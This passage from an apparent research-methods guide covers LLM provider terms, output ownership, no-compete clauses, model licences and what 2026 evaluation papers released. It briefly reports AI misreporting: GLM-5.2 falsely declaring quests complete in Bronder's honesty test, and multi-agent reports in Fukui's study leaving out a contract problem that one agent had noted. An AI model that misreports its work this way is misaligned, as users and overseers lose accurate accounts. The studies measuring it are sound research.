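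Repeating runs reduces random error, but it can't recover the behaviour of a model that the provider has changed. Suppose the expected accuracy in the 200-item example falls from 70% to 66% after an update. With ten runs before and ten after, the 4-point drop would probably stand out from the 2.6-point range. A hundred runs each would narrow the range to 0.8 points and make the drop unmistakable, but the second team would still be measuring the updated model.

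If the provider updates the model during a study, averaging repeated runs can give a misleading result. Five runs at 70% before the update and five at 66% after it average 68%, which is neither version's score. Doing all ten runs within one hour avoids this, but if the service has a fault during that hour, the scores will reflect the fault, however closely they agree.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that the model does not change. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would be violated if a provider changed the service or reused stored replies. They sent their requests in bulk jobs and did not know what order the providers processed them in, so they could not check for gradual change.

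Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe earlier work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated labelling tasks over several months. The language models varied more than human crowd workers, except for a Llama model that the researchers ran themselves and no provider could alter. Provider changes may explain part of the difference between the Llama model and the others, but the same pattern would appear if the Llama model simply varied less from run to run.

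Researchers can better distinguish sampling variation from changes to the service by doing several runs on each of several days. If scores vary as much within a day as between days, sampling alone can explain the variation. If scores shift on one date and stay there, the service has probably changed, and the paper should report the results before and after that date separately.

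## What provider terms allow researchers to publish

A second team can recompute a published score only if the researcher releases the outputs, and that release is subject to the provider's terms, which every API user has accepted. The largest providers mostly let customers publish what their models return, but a no-compete clause bars customers from using the service or its outputs to build a rival model. This clause is hard to apply when a researcher releases outputs as open data, because people who never accepted the terms can then train models on those outputs.

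### Who owns the outputs

OpenAI's contract for API customers is its Services Agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI agrees that the customer owns all output, and it assigns to the customer whatever rights it has in that output, "if any". The version dated 1 January 2026 keeps this assignment, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. OpenAI includes the words "if any" because the law may not recognise any rights in machine-made text. The clause settles ownership only between OpenAI and its customer, so if a reply reproduces a passage from a textbook, the textbook's publisher keeps its rights.

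Anthropic's commercial terms, which took effect on 17 June 2025, also give API customers ownership of their outputs, but Anthropic assigns its own rights in them only if the customer complies with the terms. Anthropic could argue that a researcher who broke the terms never received those rights. If the outputs carry no copyright, Anthropic had no copyright to assign, and the condition has little effect.

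Owning a text usually includes the freedom to publish it, and OpenAI's other documents indicate that it expects customers to do so. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, promise to cover API customers if a third party claims that their "use or distribution" of output infringes the third party's intellectual property. OpenAI would be unlikely to offer this cover if it forbade distribution. The cover excludes beta services and output the customer has modified, among other things, so a dataset of shortened or translated replies may fall outside it.

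Two other clauses in the Services Agreement could affect publication. The first requires each party to keep the other's confidential information secret, and this includes the customer's inputs and outputs. Since the customer owns that content, the clause is most naturally read as stopping OpenAI, not the customer, from disclosing it. The second forbids each party to put the other's name on its website, or to make public statements about their relationship, without written permission. Read literally, it might cover a laboratory web page that names OpenAI. OpenAI welcomes research on its API in its publication policy, which suggests that the company does not read the clause so broadly. But the agreement overrides the policy if the two conflict, so a team that wants to acknowledge free credits from OpenAI would be wise to ask first. The May 2025 text of the agreement has no clause on publishing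 benchmark results.

For Google, xAI and DeepSeek, the table below relies on a draft review from August 2026 by the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Apache wanted to know whether contributors could put machine-written code into open-source projects.

| Service | Who owns the outputs | Conditions relevant to a released dataset | Date of terms or review |
|---|---|---|---|
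| OpenAI API | Customer | No use of outputs to develop competing models, with an exception for some classifiers | Text of May 2025; current version dated 1 January 2026 |
| ChatGPT, individual accounts | User | The same ban without the exception; no automated extraction; no presenting outputs as human work | 1 January 2026 |
| Anthropic API | Customer, subject to compliance | No access to the service to train competing models | 17 June 2025 |
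| Claude app, individual accounts | User, subject to compliance | A broader ban on developing models; no automated access | 8 October 2025 |
| Gemini API, free and paid | Google claims no ownership | Extra limits on answers that use Google Search or Maps | 11 August 2026 |
| Grok, free and SuperGrok | User | None that follows the outputs | 14 August 2026 |
| DeepSeek app and API | User | Check published outputs and mark them as AI-generated | 11 August 2026 |

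Apache looked only for conditions that apply to people who receive an output. It lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs as having no such conditions, although both companies have no-compete clauses. The entries for Google, xAI and DeepSeek therefore do not rule out a no-compete clause that binds only the customer.

### API, consumer and trial accounts

Companies set different terms for their apps and their APIs, which affects how researchers may collect data. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individual users outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, forbid users to extract output automatically. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. The contract-law researcher would therefore break the terms by using a script to type the 200 questions into either app, even though the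 user owns each reply, but could send the same questions through the API without breaking them.

Free access can bring further limits. Anthropic's consumer terms allow evaluation use only for personal, non-commercial purposes, and it's unclear whether a funded university project counts as personal. Apache found that Google may use prompts and responses from the unpaid tier of the Gemini API to improve its products. This could expose unpublished test questions to a company that trains models, though it doesn't restrict publication. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on API customers' content by default, but both may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out.

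Customers who reach a model through a cloud company accept another set of terms. Apache found that the terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI date from March 2024, and it advises customers to check the version shown when they request access. Large institutions may also have negotiated their own contracts. In the version of its agreement for US government customers, approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI kept the no-compete clause but gave up its right to suspend the service merely because the customer broke the agreement. Before relying on the public terms, a university researcher should therefore ask whether the university has its own contract.

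### What the no-compete clause restricts

OpenAI's business customers may not use output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The agreement does not define competition. It exempts models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute them or sell access to them. It also lets customers train on outputs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

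Anthropic's terms for API customers restrict the purposes for which they use the service, while OpenAI's clause restricts what they do with the output. Unless Anthropic expressly approves, customers may not access its services to build a competing product, which includes training competing AI models. They also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so.

Suppose the contract-law researcher now has several plans for the 200 replies:

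- Publishing the replies so that others can check the 82% develops no model, so neither company's clause forbids it.
- Using the replies to train a private classifier that sorts contracts by type fits OpenAI's exception. Under Anthropic's API terms, the question is whether the classifier competes with Claude, which seems unlikely.
- Publishing the classifier's weights takes it outside OpenAI's exception. The researcher would then have to argue that it doesn't compete with OpenAI's products.
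- Training a general chatbot on the replies and releasing it is the case that the clauses are meant to stop.

Social scientists and medical researchers often use a large model to label documents and then train a smaller classifier on the labels. Publishing the classifier would make the study easier to repeat, because its file is fixed and nobody can withdraw it, but the exception applies only if the researchers keep that file private.

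Anthropic's consumer terms are harder to interpret. They forbid using the service to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI or machine-learning models. This could cover only models that compete with Claude, or it could treat training any model as competition, in which case even a private classifier would break the terms. Researchers who plan to train anything on Claude's replies are safer with an API account. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also permit training through its own fine-tuning services, if the customer uses the resulting model only within those services.

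### Outputs in an open dataset

Researchers commonly publish data under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and reuse the material for any purpose, including commercial use and training a chatbot, if they credit the source. The contract-law researcher has promised OpenAI not to use the replies to train a competing model, but releasing them under CC BY would give everyone else permission to do so.

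On a literal reading, publishing the replies does not break that promise. OpenAI's business customers agree not to train competing models on outputs and not to permit their end users to do so. End users are people who use the customer's account or an application the customer has built, so someone who downloads a data file is not an end user. The agreement also does not require customers to impose this restriction on people who receive their outputs.

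The terms are also hard to enforce against someone who downloads the file and trains on it, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The clause might not cover even another OpenAI customer. The agreement defines output as what the service returns to the customer's own input, and states that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. OpenAI could object that this definition was written only to settle ownership.

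Intent would probably matter more in a dispute than these definitions. A file of 200 marked exam answers is evidence for a published score, while a million long replies advertised as training data for chatbots looks like a way around the clause. Anthropic would have an extra argument against whoever compiled the larger file, because it bans supporting third parties. That argument has a gap too, since Anthropic forbids accessing its services to build a competitor, and people who train on a downloaded file need never access them.

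A researcher can license only the rights they hold. They probably own copyright in the questions, the answer key and the script, but may hold none in the replies. CC BY is still useful for the parts the researcher wrote. For the replies, the researcher can write an accurate notice by licensing any rights they hold and giving the provider, the model and the date of the terms. A ban on training competing models would respect the provider's wishes, but the dataset would no longer be under plain CC BY, and a journal that requires open data might reject it.

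### Outputs with special limits

Providers restrict the output of some features much more tightly than ordinary text. Gemini can base, or "ground", an answer on results from Google Search or Google Maps. Apache reports that the terms for grounded results on Vertex AI bar customers, and the end users and third parties who receive them, from caching, syndicating, reselling, analysing or training on them. The Gemini API has similar limits on displaying, caching and modifying grounded results.

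A study of how well Gemini answers legal questions with web search turned on would need to do several of these things: store the replies, analyse them and give them to a second team. Replies generated without search are not affected, so researchers who don't need search should turn it off. Those who do should ask Google for permission before collecting data, because the restriction on caching could apply before anything is published.

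OpenAI's assignment of rights also excludes third-party content. If ChatGPT retrieves a page or receives data from an outside application, the owner's terms apply to that material wherever it appears in the reply. Logs from studies of agents can contain whole web pages that the model retrieved, and the researcher may own the model's output but have no right to republish those pages.

Under a separate rule for ChatGPT's spoken replies, users may not distribute them as standalone audio files, and OpenAI does not assign them to the user. A team that studies the voice feature therefore can't simply attach its recordings to the paper. On Amazon's Bedrock service, certain models, such as an image generator, add watermarks or other provenance data that neither the customer nor later recipients may remove. Apache found that this does not affect ordinary text or code.

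### Saying that a text is machine-made

Several providers want readers to know that a model wrote the text. DeepSeek asks people who publish its outputs to verify them and mark them as AI-generated. Microsoft requires customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure to disclose that output is AI-generated. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to present output as human work, while Google forbids users of the Gemini app to do so in order to deceive.

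A dataset with a column headed "model reply" meets these requirements. The Apache Software Foundation's draft *Generative AI Tool Terms* distinguishes a notice that the publisher must add from one that every later recipient must preserve. Only the second kind restricts the material after release. DeepSeek's rule is of the first kind, so copying ten replies from the dataset into a new file creates no duty to DeepSeek.

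The requirement to verify is harder to apply to research. Someone who publishes a model's advice should check that it is true, but a benchmark has to include the wrong answers because they are part of the result. Marking each reply as right or wrong, as the contract-law study does, seems a reasonable way to comply.

Under OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, people who post outputs on social media should review each one by hand, attribute it to themselves or their company, and state that it is AI-generated "in a way no user could reasonably miss". They should not share anything that may offend others. Authors who publish books or stories written partly with the API must explain the model's role, for example in a foreword. The policy is undated, and parts of it are evidently old because its suggested wording still mentions GPT-3, but both the business agreement and the consumer terms make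 it binding.

The policy covers research in its own section, which has no rule about manual review or offensive content. OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API so that others can evaluate its models and find their weaknesses. It asks researchers to report safety and security problems to the company, and says it may take "appropriate actions" to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse. The policy is therefore good support for publishing the contract-law replies. A team that wants to release harmful replies it obtained by defeating a model's safeguards has less certainty, because OpenAI doesn't say what the appropriate actions might be.

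### Licences for open weights

A model with public weights is not always free of conditions on its outputs. Many developers use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, two standard open-source licences with no rules about what the model generates. Others write their own. Apache's review, with readings dated 11 to 15 August 2026, found differences even within one family of models:

| Model weights | Conditions relevant to outputs |
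|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (original release) and DeepSeek-Coder | Limits on permitted uses extend to any use of the outputs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, R1 and V4-Pro | None (MIT) |
| Llama 2, Code Llama and Llama 4 | Limits on using outputs to improve other models |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B size | Non-commercial research or evaluation only; credit to Qwen if a distributed model was trained on the outputs |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B Instruct | None (Apache 2.0) |
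| StarCoder and StarCoder2 | Disclaimers required for generated code |
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu | None (MIT) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, from OpenAI | None (Apache 2.0) |

Outputs from the 3B and 7B sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder fall under different licence conditions, even if a researcher used both in one experiment. The exact version therefore matters as much for publishing outputs as for repeating the experiment. If a paper reports only "DeepSeek-V3", readers can't tell whether the outputs came from the original release, which has a more restrictive licence, or from the March 2025 update, V3-0324, which has the MIT licence.

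The terms also depend on how researchers access a model. Those who run DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines need only follow the MIT licence, while those who use DeepSeek's own service must follow its terms, including the rule about marking published text. Hugging Face, which hosts many companies' models, defers to each model's licence on outputs, so its customers have to read both that licence and Hugging Face's terms.

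Self-hosted models under MIT or Apache 2.0 licenses are the simplest choice for producing a dataset that others may reuse freely. Researchers can also keep running them without depending on a provider that might retire them. They are an option only when the research question doesn't depend on a closed-weight model.

### Whether the terms can be enforced

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025), a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that many of these terms may not be legally enforceable in the United States. They start with copyright, which lets a company that licenses a novel set conditions because copying the novel without permission is illegal. They argue that model outputs and weights are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear whether a model provider has anything to license.

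OpenAI could still sue for breach of contract. In the US, contract claims fall under state law, while copyright is federal. Copyright preemption allows federal law to override a state-law claim that would in effect create a private version of copyright. If a court applied this doctrine to a no-compete clause, OpenAI could not use the clause to restrict copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley say that recent trends in the courts may weaken such contract claims, although federal circuits differ. They expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use.

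They think two other federal laws offer providers limited help: the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is aimed at hacking. They also note that users often break the terms in public, yet by 2025 model creators had only suspended some accounts, and none had sought damages or a court order.

The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence against enforceability than the copyright argument is. A company that expects to win may still decide not to sue because the defendant is abroad, the damage is small or a case against academics would look bad. OpenAI's agreement also requires private arbitration for most disputes, so a claim against a customer might never produce a public ruling. Henderson and Lemley themselves call enforceability "questionable" and do not claim that every term is void.

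The preemption argument offers researchers limited reassurance. OpenAI's business agreement applies Irish law to customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, so the American doctrine of preemption does not apply to them. Providers can also close an account without going to court. OpenAI may limit or suspend the service if a customer breaks the agreement or its policies, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend consumer accounts at any time without notice.

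For a study that others may want to check, losing the account can be worse than a small damages claim, because the researcher could no longer run the original prompts or test a suspected error before the provider retires the model. With Claude Fable 5.2, the loss could also end any conversation that depends on hidden reasoning. The financial risk is usually modest. OpenAI caps most liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

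The provider therefore has more power over the researcher, who needs the account, than over a third party who trains on the published data. A researcher who wants to avoid trouble has reason to follow even a clause that a court might not enforce.

### Why providers want the clause

Providers have a serious commercial reason for the no-compete clause. Developing a leading model is expensive, and a rival can copy some of its abilities by training on its replies, a process called distillation. Henderson and Lemley accept that researchers have shown this can be done fairly easily, and that model creators have few other ways to protect their work. Technical barriers are imperfect because any useful reply can also be used as training data. If copyright doesn't apply, providers have to rely mostly on the contract.

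Disputes over distillation are also hard to settle from outside. In 2023 a news report alleged that a prominent researcher had left Google because the company trained its Bard chatbot on data from ChatGPT. Google denied using ChatGPT data to train Bard. The text of a reply does not reliably show who trained on it, and models trained on public web pages will pick up some machine-written text by accident. A public dataset of replies makes these disputes even harder to settle, because an accused company can say that it downloaded the replies and never queried the rival's model.

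One argument against the clause is that providers trained their models on content scraped from the web, generally without permission, and now forbid others to do the same to them, as Henderson and Lemley note. Another is that the clause restricts more than large-scale copying. A provider loses little when a hospital team releases a small classifier trained on a few thousand labels from its model, but under OpenAI's wording the team can't be sure that this is allowed.

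Henderson and Lemley think it would be better if many of the terms were unenforceable, because they discourage good-faith research and limit competition. They concede that companies would then have even fewer ways to fight misuse, and propose that legislatures define which uses are illegal. That would give researchers clearer rules, but only once a legislature had acted. A narrower clause that prohibited large-scale distillation but did not restrict published research data would address most of the providers' concern sooner.

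Providers have also turned to technical measures that limit what researchers can publish. Anthropic, for example, hides Claude's reasoning, so researchers may have no reasoning to publish even if the contract allows them to publish everything the API returns.

### Rules about the experiment itself

Besides the rules on outputs, usage policies limit what researchers may do with the model. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the policies of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They started with Anthropic's policy, the most detailed, checked the others against it clause by clause, and sorted the rules into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. Only four categories appeared in all five policies: illegal activity, violence and hate, child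 safety, and abuse of the platform.

These counts don't measure how free a researcher is, because a short policy can leave more to guesswork than a long one that says exactly what is forbidden. The right document can also be difficult to find. Davidson and colleagues found it hard to tell which Google products each of three documents covered: the Gemini API terms, the wider API terms and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

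They identified several kinds of ordinary research that might break the rules:

- OpenAI requires its approval for national security or intelligence uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a way of requesting it. This could affect studies of online extremism and projects with military funding.
- Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI forbids this in workplaces and schools. Researchers often measure emotion and sentiment in text.
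- OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which is close to what some computational social scientists do.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict impersonating humans, which could rule out experiments in which participants do not know whether a person or a model is replying.
- Tests that try to defeat a model's safeguards would break rules against bypassing them, even when their purpose is to find weaknesses.

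A breach at this stage can affect publication later. It gives the provider grounds to close the account, and under Anthropic's terms it puts the assignment of the outputs in doubt. The released prompts and outputs would also document the breach.

Davidson and colleagues analysed the wording of the documents, not how companies apply them, and they recommend interviewing affected researchers. Their examples show where a strict reading would cause trouble, but not how often providers have stopped a study. Providers also change their terms, so researchers should save a dated copy when they collect their data. OpenAI promises business customers at least 30 days' notice of changes it judges material, and treats continued use as acceptance.

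### Protection for good-faith research

To remove this uncertainty, Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms. The addendum would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under suitable ethical oversight. They suggest modelling it on existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets, and want policymakers and research institutions to press for it.

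The proposal would mostly help with what researchers may ask a model to do. To help with reproducibility, the addendum would also need to cover what happens after the experiment. It could allow researchers to publish raw outputs and to release a small model trained on the labels with the paper, and specify that a reader's later use of the outputs does not put the researcher in breach. It would also have to define who counts as a researcher. Ethical oversight is a reasonable test for universities, but independent researchers often have no ethics board, and a company could present a distillation project as research.

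Providers have so far made narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists a vulnerability disclosure policy that defines good faith for people who find and report security flaws. OpenAI also runs a Researcher Access Program, which offers subsidised API use and whose priorities include misuse, fairness and robustness. Anthropic's terms allow for programmes that give approved customers access to restricted models or features. Anthropic may change or end a programme, or a customer's access to it, with the notice specified in that programme's terms. It can also approve exceptions to its no-compete clause.

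Each of these arrangements requires the provider's consent, and a subsidy does not give permission to publish. They are most useful before data collection starts, when a researcher can still ask for written approval and change the design if the provider refuses. The contract-law study needs none of them. The researcher used the API, did not turn on web search and did not train a model, so they can publish the 200 replies online with the paper under OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

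## What researchers release and what they withhold

Among researchers who are free to publish a model's replies, some release all of them, some release only part, and some publish only scores or totals. The examples below come from eight 2026 papers. Because they are not a survey, they show the range of choices but not how common each one is.

### Releasing everything

Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, studied how the design of an honesty test changes its result. A language model, GLM-5.2, played a text adventure and had to declare its quest complete, unreachable or not yet decidable. The game software checked each declaration against the quest's actual status, so no human or model judge was needed. Adding one sentence that explained how to win cut the number of false declarations from 18 in 59 games to none in 58.

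Bronder released the code, the experiment plans and the complete game logs under CC BY. A reader can download the logs, check them against the published checksums and run the scripts to recompute every table. Bronder withheld only some held-out game worlds, so that they can still be used to test later models.

The release also includes a review of provider terms, dated 15 July 2026. Bronder concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and z.ai, which hosted GLM-5.2, all let customers publish outputs as research data. However, z.ai restricts the use of its outputs to train or label other models, and CC BY has no such limit. Bronder kept the CC BY licence but labelled the z.ai files as AI-generated and attached a notice about z.ai's terms. Running GLM-5.2's MIT-licensed weights on other hardware would have avoided the conflict.

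When scores depend on human judgement, releasing all the outputs and scores lets readers judge the outputs for themselves. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether chatbots offer comfort in place of practical help. They wrote 230 scenarios and collected 4,134 replies from 18 models. They each scored every reply by imagining it without its purely supportive sentences and asking whether the rest was still a complete answer. Two independent raters scored 191 of the replies and agreed closely with Ariel and Laban. Because the paper's release includes all the replies and both sets of scores, anyone can extend that check to the other 3,943.

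Fukui released transcripts for *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) so that readers could check whether the quoted examples were typical. Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four long documents and asked models to review the documents. Either a single agent read the whole document, or five agents each read only some sections and the system combined their reviews into one report. Most models found most of the contradictions when working alone but missed nearly all of them when the work was divided.

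The paper describes three runs in which the combined report mentioned none of the four contradictions. In one, an agent had accurately described the contract's one-sided structure in a private record, but the report did not warn the client. These private records contain the agents' answers to questions that Fukui asked on a separate channel, not the hidden reasoning that some providers withhold from customers.

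The release includes every run in which the report missed all four contradictions, because a sceptical reader might suspect that Fukui chose the three most striking ones. Fukui also tried to count such behaviour with an automated judge, but 50% to 83% of the cases it flagged were wrong, depending on the prompt version. Fukui therefore had no reliable score to publish, and the transcripts are the main evidence.

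### Errors that scores can hide

Raw outputs can reveal mistakes that no analysis of the scores would find. In one of Bronder's games, the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the software recorded that the model had stopped and declared the quest complete. In a table of item-level scores, this game would look the same as one in which the model had actually made a false declaration.

Dipankar Sarkar, an outside reader, found a larger problem in the work of Hennadii Kutomanov, who gives models a text of random words and rules for replacing some of them. Kutomanov's first study checked only the words that a rule covered. Sarkar reanalysed the published answers from GPT-4o mini and found that the model had also changed words that no rule covered. Sarkar examined the 38% of answers that had kept the original line structure. In 66% of those with this error, the model had made every required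 replacement correctly, so the original scoring counted no errors.

Kutomanov confirmed the finding and redesigned the method. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes the new version, which separately measures whether a model loses its place in the text, applies a rule wrongly or changes a word it should have left alone. Sarkar could not have found the problem if the first study had released only its scores.

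*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026) describes a similar mistake with pictures. Hill asked commercial image systems to reproduce pictures exactly and measured how close the results were. An early draft reported that Gemini sometimes inverted the brightness of one photograph. While preparing a figure, Hill looked at the images and saw that Gemini had turned the photograph upright, whereas Hill's software had loaded the original sideways, so the two no longer matched. Hill withdrew both experiments based on that photograph.

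### Releasing part of the outputs

Kutomanov's new study covers seven models, and how much of the data is public for each model depends on how Kutomanov accessed it. The release includes every prompt and answer for two OpenAI models and two Google models. Kutomanov justifies this by citing the two companies' terms on who owns outputs.

Kutomanov accessed the other three models, from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, through free endpoints covered by NVIDIA's trial terms. Kutomanov says section 4.2 of those terms bars customers from distributing the generated content. For these models, the release contains only fitted curves and summary statistics.

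Readers can check only part of the comparison between models. One of the main results is the number of rules at which a model's chance of applying a rule correctly falls to 50%. Anyone can recompute the highest estimate, 36.4 rules for GPT-4o mini, from the published answers, but readers cannot check the lowest, 10.0 rules for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

The free service was the obstacle to releasing the replies, and running the models another way might have avoided it. Ariel and Laban ran a Nemotron model locally and published its replies. Free access saves money but can make the results harder to check, so researchers should read the trial terms before they collect data.

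Hill decided what to release and what to withhold mostly based on the licences of the input pictures. Hill sent each of 200 pictures to six systems three times and received 3,588 images.

| Source of the input | Images returned | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pictures that Hill generated with AI, and 71 photographs whose licences allow altered versions | 2,178 | Open |
| 50 portraits from a dataset restricted to non-commercial research | 888 | On request, for non-commercial research |
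| 29 photographs with NoDerivs licences | 522 | Withheld |

A NoDerivs licence lets people share a photograph but not altered versions of it. Hill therefore published the 29 photographs but withheld the versions the image systems made from them. Hill also may not redistribute the original portraits, but lists a source and a checksum for each so that readers can confirm they have downloaded the right file.

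Hill published the measurements for all 3,588 images, including the 522 that were withheld. A reader can use these measurements to recompute the paper's main result, that a simple classifier correctly identifies the system behind an image 51.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. But nobody outside the study can redo the measurements on the withheld images, so Hill's statement that the deposit contains all the outputs and reference pictures behind the results is too broad.

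A second team also can't send the same requests, even while all six systems are available. Hill slightly altered each picture with a proprietary program before sending it, and neither the program nor the altered pictures are public. Kutomanov also kept private the software that selected which combinations of text length and rules to test. That matters less, because the published answers show which combinations were selected.

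Studies of models that search the web collect other people's text as well as the model's. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, asked ten such models 11,200 questions and checked whether the pages they cited supported their answers. The released dataset includes the addresses and metadata of the cited pages, but not their text.

A reader can use the published labels to recompute the finding that 30.6% of citations distort their source. To check whether a particular label is right, the reader has to fetch the cited page again, and it may have changed or disappeared. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the 396,670 addresses, partly because many forums block automated visitors. Google's limits on search-based answers may also apply to similar datasets.

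### Releasing labels or totals instead of text

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of real conversations, to measure whether people leave a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request. Kireyev compared users who made nearly identical requests but, partly by chance, received either a refusal or an answer. For about half of the models that the method could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue.

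Kireyev released no conversations apart from short excerpts in the paper. For each conversation, the dataset has a label that records whether the model refused, a score for how risky the request was, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the request), and a key that identifies the conversation in the original collection. Readers with access to that collection can use the key to find the text and check the label.

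This check is worth doing because the two automated judges that produced the labels agreed on only 89% of the replies they both labelled. It depends on the original collections remaining available. Both collections restrict access, and if one closed, readers could no longer use its keys to find the text and verify the labels.

In *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested whether Borealis 2, a Norwegian model built on Google's Gemma 4, gives outdated legal figures more often than Gemma 4 does. Nicolaysen released the analysis code, the results and a hash record of the stored answers, but withheld the questions and the answers themselves. Nicolaysen ran both open-weight models on rented GPUs, so no API provider's terms applied to the outputs.

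Readers can redo the main significance test from the published counts. Both models gave a usable answer to 411 questions. Borealis 2 alone was outdated on 10 of them and Gemma 4 alone on 11. If the two models were equally likely to be outdated, each of these 21 cases would be a coin flip, and Borealis 2 would account for at least 10 of them 66.8% of the time, which matches the reported p-value of 0.668. Readers can't recompute the confidence interval from the totals, because that calculation groups related questions.

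Without the text of the replies, readers also can't try a different scoring rule. Nicolaysen's script accepted an answer only if a line began with the Norwegian word for "answer". For a smaller model, borealis-4b, the script could not parse 159 of 916 replies, and 148 of those contained the required word somewhere else. A more lenient script might have recovered many of them. Nicolaysen reports these counts but left the scores as they were.

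### Keeping test questions out of training data

Nicolaysen's questions are not public, and Bronder withheld some game worlds. Researchers often withhold test material to avoid test-set contamination, which happens when a model trains on the questions later used to test it. Developers collect much of their training text from the web. If that text includes a test and its answers, the model may remember them and get a score that overstates its ability.

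Suppose the contract-law researcher publishes the 200 questions, the answer key and the replies, and a later model trains on them. Without that training, the model would answer 164 questions correctly. If it has memorised the answers to half of the other 36, it will score 182, or 91%, without being any better at answering other questions about contract law.

Publishing the data does not affect the original result, because the tested snapshot finished training before the release. A second team can still recompute the reported 82% from the stored replies. Contamination affects only later uses of the questions, especially tests of the same claim on newer models, which may have trained on them. It is therefore a better reason to withhold a benchmark that researchers will use for years than to withhold the questions from a single study.

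Withholding only the questions may not keep them secret, because replies often repeat them. A reply that begins "The penalty clause is void because the sum is out of proportion to the loss" reveals much of the question and probably the correct answer. Scores for each question, listed under anonymous numbers, reveal neither but still let another team check the statistics.

Researchers have several ways to limit contamination:

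- **Private test sets.** The researcher publishes none of the questions and tests new models on request. Outsiders cannot spot a badly written question or a wrong answer in the key. The questions may also reach a provider during testing. Nicolaysen's earlier study sent the same 916 questions to Gemma 4 through Google's API, so they are closed to the public but Google has received them.
- **Held-out items.** The researcher publishes some items and keeps similar ones back, as Bronder did. If a later model does much better on the public items than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. The comparison works only if the two groups were equally difficult to begin with.
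- **Generated items.** A program creates new items whenever someone needs them. Kutomanov's texts consist of random words, so memorising the published ones would not help with new ones. This works well for artificial tasks but is much harder for questions that need a lawyer to write and check them.
- **Marker strings.** The researcher puts the same long random code, often called a canary string, in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a file that included it.

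Marker strings work only if developers cooperate. They also fail when someone copies a question into a forum post or translates it and leaves out the string, so a model that cannot complete the string may still have seen the questions. Researchers should also add the string to files of raw outputs, which can reveal as much as the test itself.

Ariel and Laban published all 230 scenarios and plan to test newer models on them. They warn against training on the dataset without careful consideration, but web crawlers may collect it anyway. Fukui published all sixteen planted contradictions with their answer key. A future model trained on those files could report the contradictions without comparing the sections. Both releases make the published results easier to check but make the tests less useful for evaluating later models.

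### Whether the reasons required withholding

Some researchers withheld material because a licence or contract left them little choice, while others were more cautious than the terms required.

| Material withheld | Reason given | Was withholding necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron answers (Kutomanov) | NVIDIA's trial terms | Yes, on Kutomanov's reading |
| Text from LMSYS-Chat-1M (Kireyev) | Licence bars redistribution | Yes |
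| Text from WildChat (Kireyev) | Privacy and flagged content | Not under the dataset's licence, which allows sharing with credit |
| Images made from NoDerivs photographs (Hill) | Photographers' licences | Yes, if a model's version counts as an altered photograph |
| Slightly altered input pictures (Hill) | Proprietary software | No, this was a commercial choice |
| Borealis 2 answers (Nicolaysen) | The model's licence | Not from the licence terms described |
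| Gemma 4 answers (Nicolaysen) | Analysed in pairs with Borealis 2 | No |
| Held-out game worlds (Bronder) | Future tests | No, but releasing them would defeat their purpose |

Nicolaysen's legal reasons for withholding the models' answers are the weakest. According to Nicolaysen, the Borealis 2 licence applies its restrictions to every use of the outputs, and the terms for another model in the study make users responsible for what they do with its outputs. Neither condition, as described, forbids publication. Gemma 4 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and releasing its answers alone would have let readers check that 26 of the 468 usable ones were outdated. A better reason to withhold the answers is that the questions are closed and the answers could reveal the key.

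Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold text when real people wrote the prompts. Users of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat agreed to the public release of their conversations but, as Kireyev notes, did not specifically expect research of this kind. If the original collection later removed a conversation, a second copy would also remain online. Studies that use invented questions, such as the contract-law study, don't have this problem.

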